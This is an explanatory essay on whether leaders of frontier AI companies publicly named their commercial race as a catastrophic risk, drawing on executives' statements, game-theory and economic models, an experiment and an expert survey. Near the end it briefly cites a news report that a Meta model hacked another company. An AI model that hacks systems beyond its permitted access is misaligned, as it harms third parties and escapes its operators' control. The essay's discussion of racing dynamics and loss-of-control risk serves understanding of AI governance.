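# Competition between AI companies as a risk their leaders rarely named

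## What it means for an executive to name the race between AI companies

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and for about a decade several of their leaders have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Competition among these companies may make a catastrophe more likely, because a company that fears falling behind has reason to test less, release sooner and put off safety work that takes time. Until mid-2026 the executives seldom said this in public. When they spoke of a dangerous race or a dangerous company, they usually meant a race with China or a company other than their own.

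Some AI leaders have warned about the technology in strong terms. Pillay's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* recounts that in May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The one-sentence declaration compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention competition. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%. Other executives did not warn at all. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told a summit in Paris that month that the biggest risk could be missing out.

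Before mid-2026, the leaders of AI companies named competition between them as a risk only occasionally. People at these companies have since spoken about it more openly. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that describes the competitive pressure on their employers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

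### The companies and the people who lead them

Frontier companies, or frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In December 2026 the American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and, on most lists, Meta. Sources differ on which companies count. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls the frontier a two-horse race because the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tie at about 174 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index. Berkowitz counts four big labs. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement as an employee of a frontier company, which would make five. Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier that *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared their new models with those of OpenAI, Anthropic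 and Google in late November.

Three of the American companies began when people who distrusted whoever was ahead founded a competitor. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Hassabis had co-founded. The following year Altman, Musk and several others started OpenAI, largely because they did not want Google to be the first to build very powerful AI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023. Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. As the essay *Two Anthropics* puts it, they reasoned that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reached the frontier, so such labs had to be there. They also hoped to draw rivals into a "race to the top" on safety.

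Altman is still OpenAI's chief executive. In *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, Moore (2026) reported on his appearance at an Amazon conference on 1 December. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, Musk heads SpaceXAI, which is part of his rocket company SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta.

Hassabis's statements need more care because his job changed. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that on 5 August 2026 he gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit day to day, oversees the development of its Gemini models and reports to Pichai. Hassabis made his earlier statements while running a frontier lab, but by the time he endorsed slower development in September, Kavukcuoglu was in charge of the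 models whose development would have to slow down.

The closeness of the race matters for everything the executives say about it. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company, in the largest public offering on record, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Parekh puts its annualised revenue at $81 billion and says OpenAI's is heading for about $70 billion. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its last private funding round and is preparing its own listing for 2027. The companies charge the same list price for their top models. They also compete for people. Nolan notes that before the August reshuffle, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. An executive who says that this competition is dangerous is describing the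 conditions under which his own company makes its money.

### Four things an executive can say

The simplest way for an executive to name the race is to say "we are competing". In July 2026 Musk conceded that Anthropic was in front, writing of its newest models that "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable" (quoted in Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). His post was about who was winning and gave no information about whether the contest was safe. A month later, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies in the race "don't like to frame it that way publicly". This is too strong as a claim about the contest itself, since Musk had just done so, but it fits the danger of the contest much better.

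An executive can also say that others are careless. Amodei has said he left OpenAI because he was not convinced that it had "a real and serious conviction" about safety. On this view, the danger comes from a particular company's character, and the obvious remedy is leadership by more careful people, who may well include the speaker. One way to tell this complaint from one about rivalry is to imagine the careless company gone. Most of the danger would go with it if carelessness were the whole problem, but much would remain if the problem were rivalry, because the remaining companies would still fear each other and careful people would feel the same pressure to hurry.

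Some executives describe the race as one with China. Early in 2025 Amodei described almost every decision he made as balanced on a knife's edge. Build too fast, and humanity might lose control of the technology, but "if we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win". Pillay found that even among people who regard AI as an existential risk, the belief that any American slowdown would let China pull ahead is widespread. An executive who argues this way admits that speed is dangerous, but attributes the need for it to a foreign state and leaves out competition with other American companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes the race among a handful of companies from the race between two superpowers. If American companies are ahead of China's by some margin, they could in principle all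 slow down together by that much without losing the lead. Competition with China explains why they might not slow down further, but not why they race one another within that margin.

The remaining possibility is for an executive to say that rivalry among AI companies, including his own, makes a catastrophe more likely. From here on, only this counts as naming the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei listed risks of AI, among them loss of control and help for bioterrorists, and wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make them more acute. In such a race, each company cuts care or testing because its rivals might, so all end up less safe than each would prefer. Taken alone, Amodei's sentence does not quite include Anthropic. The July statement, which he also signed, does include it, since its signers wrote that "each company" is under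 competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. That wording is enough, because an executive need not single out his own company as long as he does not exempt it.

An executive's statement must also be public to count. A private email that surfaces years later in a lawsuit is only evidence of what the executive believed. An employee also cannot name the race on behalf of the company. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, commented under the July statement that "the world is locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. But he, like everyone who commented there, wrote in a personal capacity.

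Some executives appear to believe that more competitors make AI safer, so not every failure to name the race is concealment. Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that he was drawn to the idea that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it", and that the best way to keep AI from getting out of control was to distribute it fairly equally. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, however, told Pillay of several cases in which AI teams had to "cut corners and skip steps" to beat a competitor to launch day. Both could be right, since Toner was talking about how products reach the market and Zuckerberg about who ends up holding power. But her remark shows that the argument about company rivalry was already circulating in a national magazine well over a year before the executives took it up.

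### Pacing, and slowing down alone or together

Most of these executives now endorse pacing as the remedy, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Amodei said explicitly that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin traces the preference for pacing over a pause to a kind of fatalism in the industry. People there assume that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible, so they consider an indefinite pause impractical. They hope instead to slow development enough to get safeguards in place first.

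An executive can endorse pacing without saying what rate of progress is too fast or how anyone would measure it. The day after the September statements, Berkowitz asked whether the companies would agree on what "slow" means.

They also differ on whether a company would slow down whatever its rivals do (a unilateral slowdown) or promise to slow down if its rivals do the same (a conditional slowdown). Martin compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both held back, but each gains by pressing on whatever the other does. He writes that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Investors also push against slowing down, and AI stocks fell in the week after the September statements.

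A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until someone accepts it. If every company makes one and none can check on the others, the pace may not change at all. Amodei's plan tries to address this by starting with embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did, but the commitment covers inspection, not a slowdown. Limits on the rate of progress come later in the plan, and Amodei says they require coordination across the industry and, in some forms, help from government.

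### Five questions for each case

Executives' statements about the race are often long and hedged, and a single phrase from one can make the speaker look either braver or more evasive than he was. The same five questions therefore apply to every case:

1. Whom does the speaker name as the rival?
2. Does the speaker call the race a danger, or only a fact?
3. Does the speaker include his or her own company?
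4. What remedy does the speaker propose?
5. On what condition would the speaker's company act?

A statement names the race if it identifies a rival and a danger and includes the speaker's own company. The remedy it proposes and the condition it attaches show what the speaker might have to give up, and critics have focused on the condition. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour.

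Applied to Amodei's knife-edge remark of early 2025, the questions show that he was candid about the risk but did not name the race between AI companies. He identified authoritarian countries as the rival and called speed a danger. He presented his own company as racing against China rather than as a competitor of OpenAI. He offered no remedy beyond a difficult balance, and so no condition either.

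*Pacing the Frontier* names every company and every country as rivals and warns that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. None of its signers promises that any company will slow down, whether or not its rivals do. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines and the first signatory listed, added a comment that he would like the labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

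## How rivalry between companies can raise the risk: models, an experiment and expert opinion

*Pacing the Frontier* assumes that competition among AI companies makes the technology more dangerous. If that assumption is wrong, executives who didn't mention competition in their warnings omitted nothing important. There has not yet been an AI catastrophe that researchers could trace to a race between companies, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from models, an experiment with volunteers and expert judgement.

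### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100 to the winner, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 50 on average. If only one is fast, its chance of winning is 90%. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 15% if both are fast. Both companies lose the same amount in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.

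The table gives one company's average payoff for two sizes of that loss. For example, a fast company with a careful rival expects 90 from the market. If a catastrophe costs 200, subtracting 10% of that leaves 70. All the numbers are illustrative.

| The company is | Its rival is | Payoff if a catastrophe costs 200 | Payoff if a catastrophe costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 |
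| Fast | Careful | 70 | 40 |
| Careful | Fast | −10 | −40 |
| Fast | Fast | 20 | −25 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 200, each company does better by being fast, whatever the other does. Against a careful rival it gets 70 instead of 50, and against a fast one it gets 20 instead of losing 10. Both therefore choose to be fast and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. This is a simple race to the bottom, and it is the prisoner's dilemma to which Martin compared the position of Anthropic and OpenAI. It happens even though each company knows the danger and counts its own expected loss in full.

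If the loss rises to 500, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to be careful, it should be careful too, because it then gains 50 rather than 40. If it expects the rival to be fast, it should be fast, because it then loses 25 rather than 40. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful. Once the loss passes 800, being careful is best whatever the rival does.

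How much a conditional slowdown can achieve depends on which of these games the companies are playing. In the assurance game, a promise to slow down if the rival does may be enough, provided each company can check on the other. In the prisoner's dilemma it is not enough, because a company would gain by speeding up even if it knew its rival was being careful. Only a penalty or a binding rule would hold it back.

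The assurance game arises here because the second fast company adds less danger than the first, 5 percentage points instead of 10. If each added 10 points, a company's best choice would never depend on whether it trusted its rival to be careful. Care would be best if the loss was above 400, and speed would be best if it was below 400.

A company can also lose far less in a disaster than the public does. A disaster that killed a million people could bankrupt the company, but the company cannot lose more than everything it has. Racing can therefore be worth the risk for a company even when it is far too dangerous for the public. Executives who think they would die in such a disaster have more reason to be careful, provided they think their own restraint would reduce the risk.

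### From a simple game to a model of the industry

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting its level of safety, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions. In this model, more teams and more enmity between them could increase the danger. Surprisingly, so could better information about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind can see that reducing safety slightly could put it ahead. The model is purely theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how large the effect would be for any real company.

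Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster frontier companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, so the company decides only how to split the rest. Companies that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

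Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn things that make every later model less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to models already in use. Gan calls the net benefit the "value of a month" and measures it as a fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. This value would be negative if safety research taught nobody anything, and even an industry acting as one would then have no reason to slow down. The case for slowing down in this model therefore depends on the assumption that safety researchers use the extra time well.

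A company accepts another month of delay as long as the value of that month exceeds a threshold, which Gan calls the hurdle. For an industry under a common rule, the hurdle is only the cost of waiting longer for profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The prize does not affect this hurdle, because some company will win it however fast the industry moves.

A company deciding for itself has a higher hurdle for two reasons. Its speed endangers every company, but it counts only the loss to itself. With three companies that is a third of the total, which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. Arriving a month earlier also takes some of the chance of winning away from its rivals. The full hurdle is

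Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values this comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The gap between the two hurdles is what Gan calls the racing wedge, and the contest for the prize makes up about 94% of it.

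Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario has three companies, a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed, and a 75% probability of catastrophe at that speed. He also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and chose the value of κ that produces this split. At that value, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

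| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule binds all, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

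Removing the contest for the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. That share depends heavily on the order of the steps. If each company first has to count all the harm its own speed does, while the contest continues, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects, because a company that counts a third of the harm gives triple weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

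The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan set the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, removing the contest first closed 69% of the gap and removing it second closed 20%. The average of the two orders fell from 65% to 44%. With that lower probability, most of the extra danger comes from companies ignoring the harm they do to others, which they might do even without a prize to compete for.

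In the model, the race speeds up as more companies join. Two companies would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Three would devote 50%, while four or five would use everything left after the fixed safety share, which raises the probability to 81%. These figures isolate the effect on incentives, because Gan assumed that companies all moving at a given speed create the same total danger however many there are. If each new company instead adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rose with each added company in the cases he calculated, which covered up to five companies.

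Open publication has the opposite effect. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would speed up its rivals along with itself. In the model, companies would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. This gives some support to the view that openness makes AI safer, but only if publication is full and immediate, which is not the practice at any frontier company. Gan notes that companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

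Gan also calculated what would happen if only one of the three companies slowed down. If it cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three. Extra safety work would also help little without a limit on speed. If all three companies devoted 25% of their computing power to safety, they would race faster, and the probability would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

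These percentages are not forecasts. Because Gan chose κ to make companies race at the speed he had assumed, the model cannot prove that the prize is why real companies hurry. It shows only that if AI is this dangerous and companies race this fast, impatience and indifference to others' losses are not enough to explain their speed.

Even then, no value of κ makes companies choose the assumed speed if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those researchers were not asked to assume a takeoff at full speed.

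The companies in the model also set their research share once and never adjust it when a rival pulls ahead. Gan describes another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The companies race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, much as the size of the loss determines the outcome in the simple game above. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

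### What people did in an experimental race

People make the real decisions, and they may not calculate as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play competing technology companies online. In each round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

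Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. But the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the greater the chance of a setback that wiped out all the winner's earnings from the race. The researchers varied only the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play more safely than those facing 60%, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they would play either. The group facing a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

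Analyses that the researchers had not planned gave more interesting results. If a player's opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. This fits the simple game, in which being fast is often the best reply to a fast rival. The result is not firm, though. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

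The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers stopped controlling for players' first moves. In a simpler analysis that averaged over what the players had just done, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, and if anything were less likely to.

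The design also leaves out much of what makes an AI race dangerous. A setback hurt only a winner, so one player's recklessness could not ruin the other, and two players who both chose Unsafe earned more per round than two who both chose Safe. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not test whether people take more risks with competition than without it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge these limits. Their results suggest that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but don't show whether executives with boards, investors and years to think would do the same.

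### How experts rate the danger

Expert surveys, by contrast, concern the real industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks from AI.

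"Competitive dynamics" ranked near the top of the 24 risks. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks, they expected that chance to fall to about 7%. This was one of the largest reductions for any of the risks, which suggests the experts thought people could do a lot to reduce the danger from the race. But the researchers point out that a risk that starts higher also has more room to fall.

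The category covers competition by "AI developers or state-like actors", so an expert who worried only about rivalry between the United States and China, not between companies, could have given it a high rating. The threshold for catastrophe is also far below human extinction, since either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count.

The panel's ratings warrant some caution because people rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and just 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. Specialists in a danger may well be the people who worry about it most. When the researchers asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as a summary of what experts believe rather than as measured frequencies. The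 study is good evidence that concern about racing was common among specialists well before the executives took it up in 2026, but much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

### When competition makes companies safer

Competition can also make companies more careful, because customers avoid products that harm them and a safer company can win business from its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economics of this and distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's own customers from accidents that hurt other people. When the victims are customers, market pressure can partly replace the threat of lawsuits. Where products are close substitutes, competition may even lead companies to spend more on safety than is efficient.

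Hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, are a good example from frontier AI. They annoy users and discourage banks and other cautious businesses from relying on AI. A company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage, so every company has a competitive reason to try. Trout expects competition to have the same effect on most accidents that happen often and cost customers money. He says market pressure already limits such accidents fairly well, a view that goes against the commercial interest of his employer, which insures AI products.

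The argument fails for rare catastrophes. Most victims of an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped control would never have bought anything from the company responsible. Customers also cannot compare companies' records on disasters that have not happened, so money spent on preventing them brings in little business. A start-up that is losing billions has more reason to fear being overtaken next year than being sued over an unlikely disaster. Trout concludes that for these risks "competition is driving a race to the bottom". This conclusion does suit his employer, because he then recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes.

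Trout's evidence for neglect is suggestive. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer people answered "much more" when the question gave biased AI as one example of such research, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The survey does not show that competition is the cause, since a monopolist might neglect the same research. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

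Having several companies can be dangerous even if they are not rivals. Trout describes what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse: the more well-meaning groups there are deciding independently whether to release something, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly judge it safe. Ending the rivalry would not remove this danger unless the companies also shared information or could stop one another.

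Competitors have sometimes cooperated on safety. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one company's mistake could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and later tied the price of their insurance to its findings. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself. AI companies also share a reputation, so they have a similar reason to care about one another's safety. But the nuclear operators acted only after an accident, and a federal regulator that could revoke their licences backed the arrangement.

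## Executives who say openly that they are racing

Gan's model could not be used to prove that real companies hurry because of the prize, but their executives' statements are some evidence that they do. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have all said that they wanted to beat a rival or feared arriving late. Of the four, only Musk signed a warning about the race itself, before the public knew he was joining it.

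### Microsoft and Google

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Hours later Nadella discussed Google in an interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge, and the newsletter post *Shots Fired Between Tech Behemoths in the AI Dance Battle* quotes his answer at length. He said he had waited 20 years to challenge "the 800-pound gorilla" in search and hoped Google would show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he said. The clip went viral, and The Verge wrote that Nadella was winning fans for his "stone-cold audacity".

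Nadella was talking about the search business, not about superintelligence. He also spoke of caution that day. O'Brien's *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'* (2023) reported his view that AI should also respect societal norms. But he did not connect this caution to his challenge to Google, although provoking a competitor pushes it to hurry. Later that year he called the challenge "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). He seems to have regretted overselling Bing rather than goading Google. When an interviewer asked him in mid-2023 about superintelligence, he said he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, "showing up, or showing up fast", as Pillay recounts.

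Speaking to Wired about the arrival of ChatGPT, Sundar Pichai said that Google was "still being deliberate where we need to be", OnMSFT reported.

Brin took a different tone inside Google in February 2025, the month in which Pichai told the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. "Competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot," Brin wrote to the staff who build Google's Gemini models. He thought Google had what it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He also complained, in a passage that Fortune quotes, that some people worked less than 60 hours a week and that those who did the bare minimum demoralised everyone else.

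Brin did not describe this race as dangerous. He also told staff to stop building "nanny products", a demand quoted in the headline of The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. The phrase suggests products that protect users too much, so he raised caution only to ask for less of it. He was writing to staff, and the public learned of the memo from a report in The New York Times and follow-ups by other outlets, including 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'*. His words are good evidence of how a founder of Google saw the contest and what he thought would motivate the people working on it.

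In April 2026 Brin wrote to staff again, about Google trailing Anthropic's Claude in coding. The newsletter Savvymonk describes a "strike team" set up to train coding models on Google's private code, and says some Gemini engineers must now use the company's internal AI agents for complex tasks. In the newsletter's interpretation, Brin wants AI that can write AI, because a company with such a tool would pull ahead of one that still works by hand. That would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Pacing the Frontier* warned of this kind of acceleration three months later.

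By August 2026 Pichai was writing in similar terms. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the letter to staff that announced Hassabis's change of job, he wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". The blogger John Gruber (2026) found the word "momentum" in three of the letter's 30 sentences. Google published the letter on its own site five weeks before Hassabis endorsed slower development.

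### Zuckerberg on the cost of being late

Mark Zuckerberg said he would rather risk misspending money on AI than build too slowly. His interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025), was published on 18 September 2025. Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and infrastructure through 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Zuckerberg granted that AI might be a bubble and said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side". If superintelligence came sooner than expected, he said, a company that had built too slowly would be "out of position" (Briefly, *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*).

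He was talking about the risk to Meta's place in the market. He weighed what Meta could gain against the cost of data centres and left out the risk of a catastrophe. A very rich company that makes only that comparison will nearly always choose to move fast.

Heath published more of the interview in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. Zuckerberg said he had started a new laboratory because Meta was not on course to be at the frontier, and that he meant to give each researcher far more computing power than any other lab did. He said he set no deadlines because his researchers were "very competitive" and would "put a ton of pressure on themselves". These remarks work as a recruiting pitch, since they promise equipment and ambitious colleagues. They also suggest that an executive who wanted to slow down would have to restrain his own staff, some of whom joined to win.

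Eleven months later Zuckerberg returned to his view that AI is safer when many people have it. In a 6,500-word essay published on 10 August 2026, he wrote that people and institutions with "competing interests naturally check and balance each other". He also argued that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so power will move away from individuals if those labs lead. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise. PPC Land, which analysed the essay's vocabulary, found that he named no competing laboratory.

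Zuckerberg did treat it as a danger that someone other than Meta might win the race. Because he exempted his own company, he did not name the race itself as a risk. His remedy was to give everyone access to superintelligence, and he warned against policies that would delay American releases "even by a month".

The argument is reasonable about the abuse of power, which several strong companies may well find harder than one. It is much weaker against accidents, because a balance of power between companies protects nobody if one company's catastrophe ruins them all. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* similarly objects that Zuckerberg does not explain what his plan would do about a harm that nobody can correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Zuckerberg did propose monitoring if labs achieve recursive self-improvement,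 and he promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases. But Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay came only days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company.

Zuckerberg also asked why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future", which is a fair question for Altman and Amodei. Some senior people at Meta were also uneasy about the pace. Dawn Song, its vice-president of AI research, had signed the July statement.

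### Musk, who warned and raced

Musk was warning about AI before he ran a frontier company. In 2017 he tweeted that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter described the labs as caught in an "out-of-control race".

That letter comes close to naming the race, since it identifies rival companies and calls their rivalry a danger, but it leaves out Musk's own company, xAI. He incorporated xAI at about the same time and presented it to the public only in July. By then he had recruited staff from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the company's website listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, according to Fortune (2023). Two days after the launch, Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride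 and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, raised the letter three years later, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial, and asked why Musk had not disclosed that he was setting up his own AI company. According to Adi Robertson's live blog, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of signatures. This does not explain much, because a non-binding letter can still mislead readers about whether its signer intends to hold back.

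He has given better reasons elsewhere. One is that AI will happen with or without him, and he would rather take part than watch. He told an audience of young engineers in June 2025 that he had delayed working on AI for years before reaching that conclusion, and that superintelligence could arrive that year or the next, according to Founderboat's (2025) summary of the talk.

Any founder can make this argument, and each one who acts on it makes the race harder to stop. Even one more competitor can make a difference, since in Gan's model a third company makes the first two race faster.

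Musk's other reason for competing was to keep companies like Google from having sole control of AI. He told the jury that he had helped to set up OpenAI for this reason and because he worried about safety, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He had earlier called Google's co-founder Larry Page "cavalier" about the technology. By this reasoning, a careful builder has a duty to compete with careless ones. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also said under cross-examination that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. But he had founded xAI as a for-profit company, so by that standard it was unsafe from the start.

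The jury found for OpenAI, but the trial did not settle how sincere Musk was. An employee of OpenAI, the company Musk was suing, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning the safety of Musk's plan for AGI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI's side argued that Musk had sued to damage a competitor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the wider question out of court, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026).

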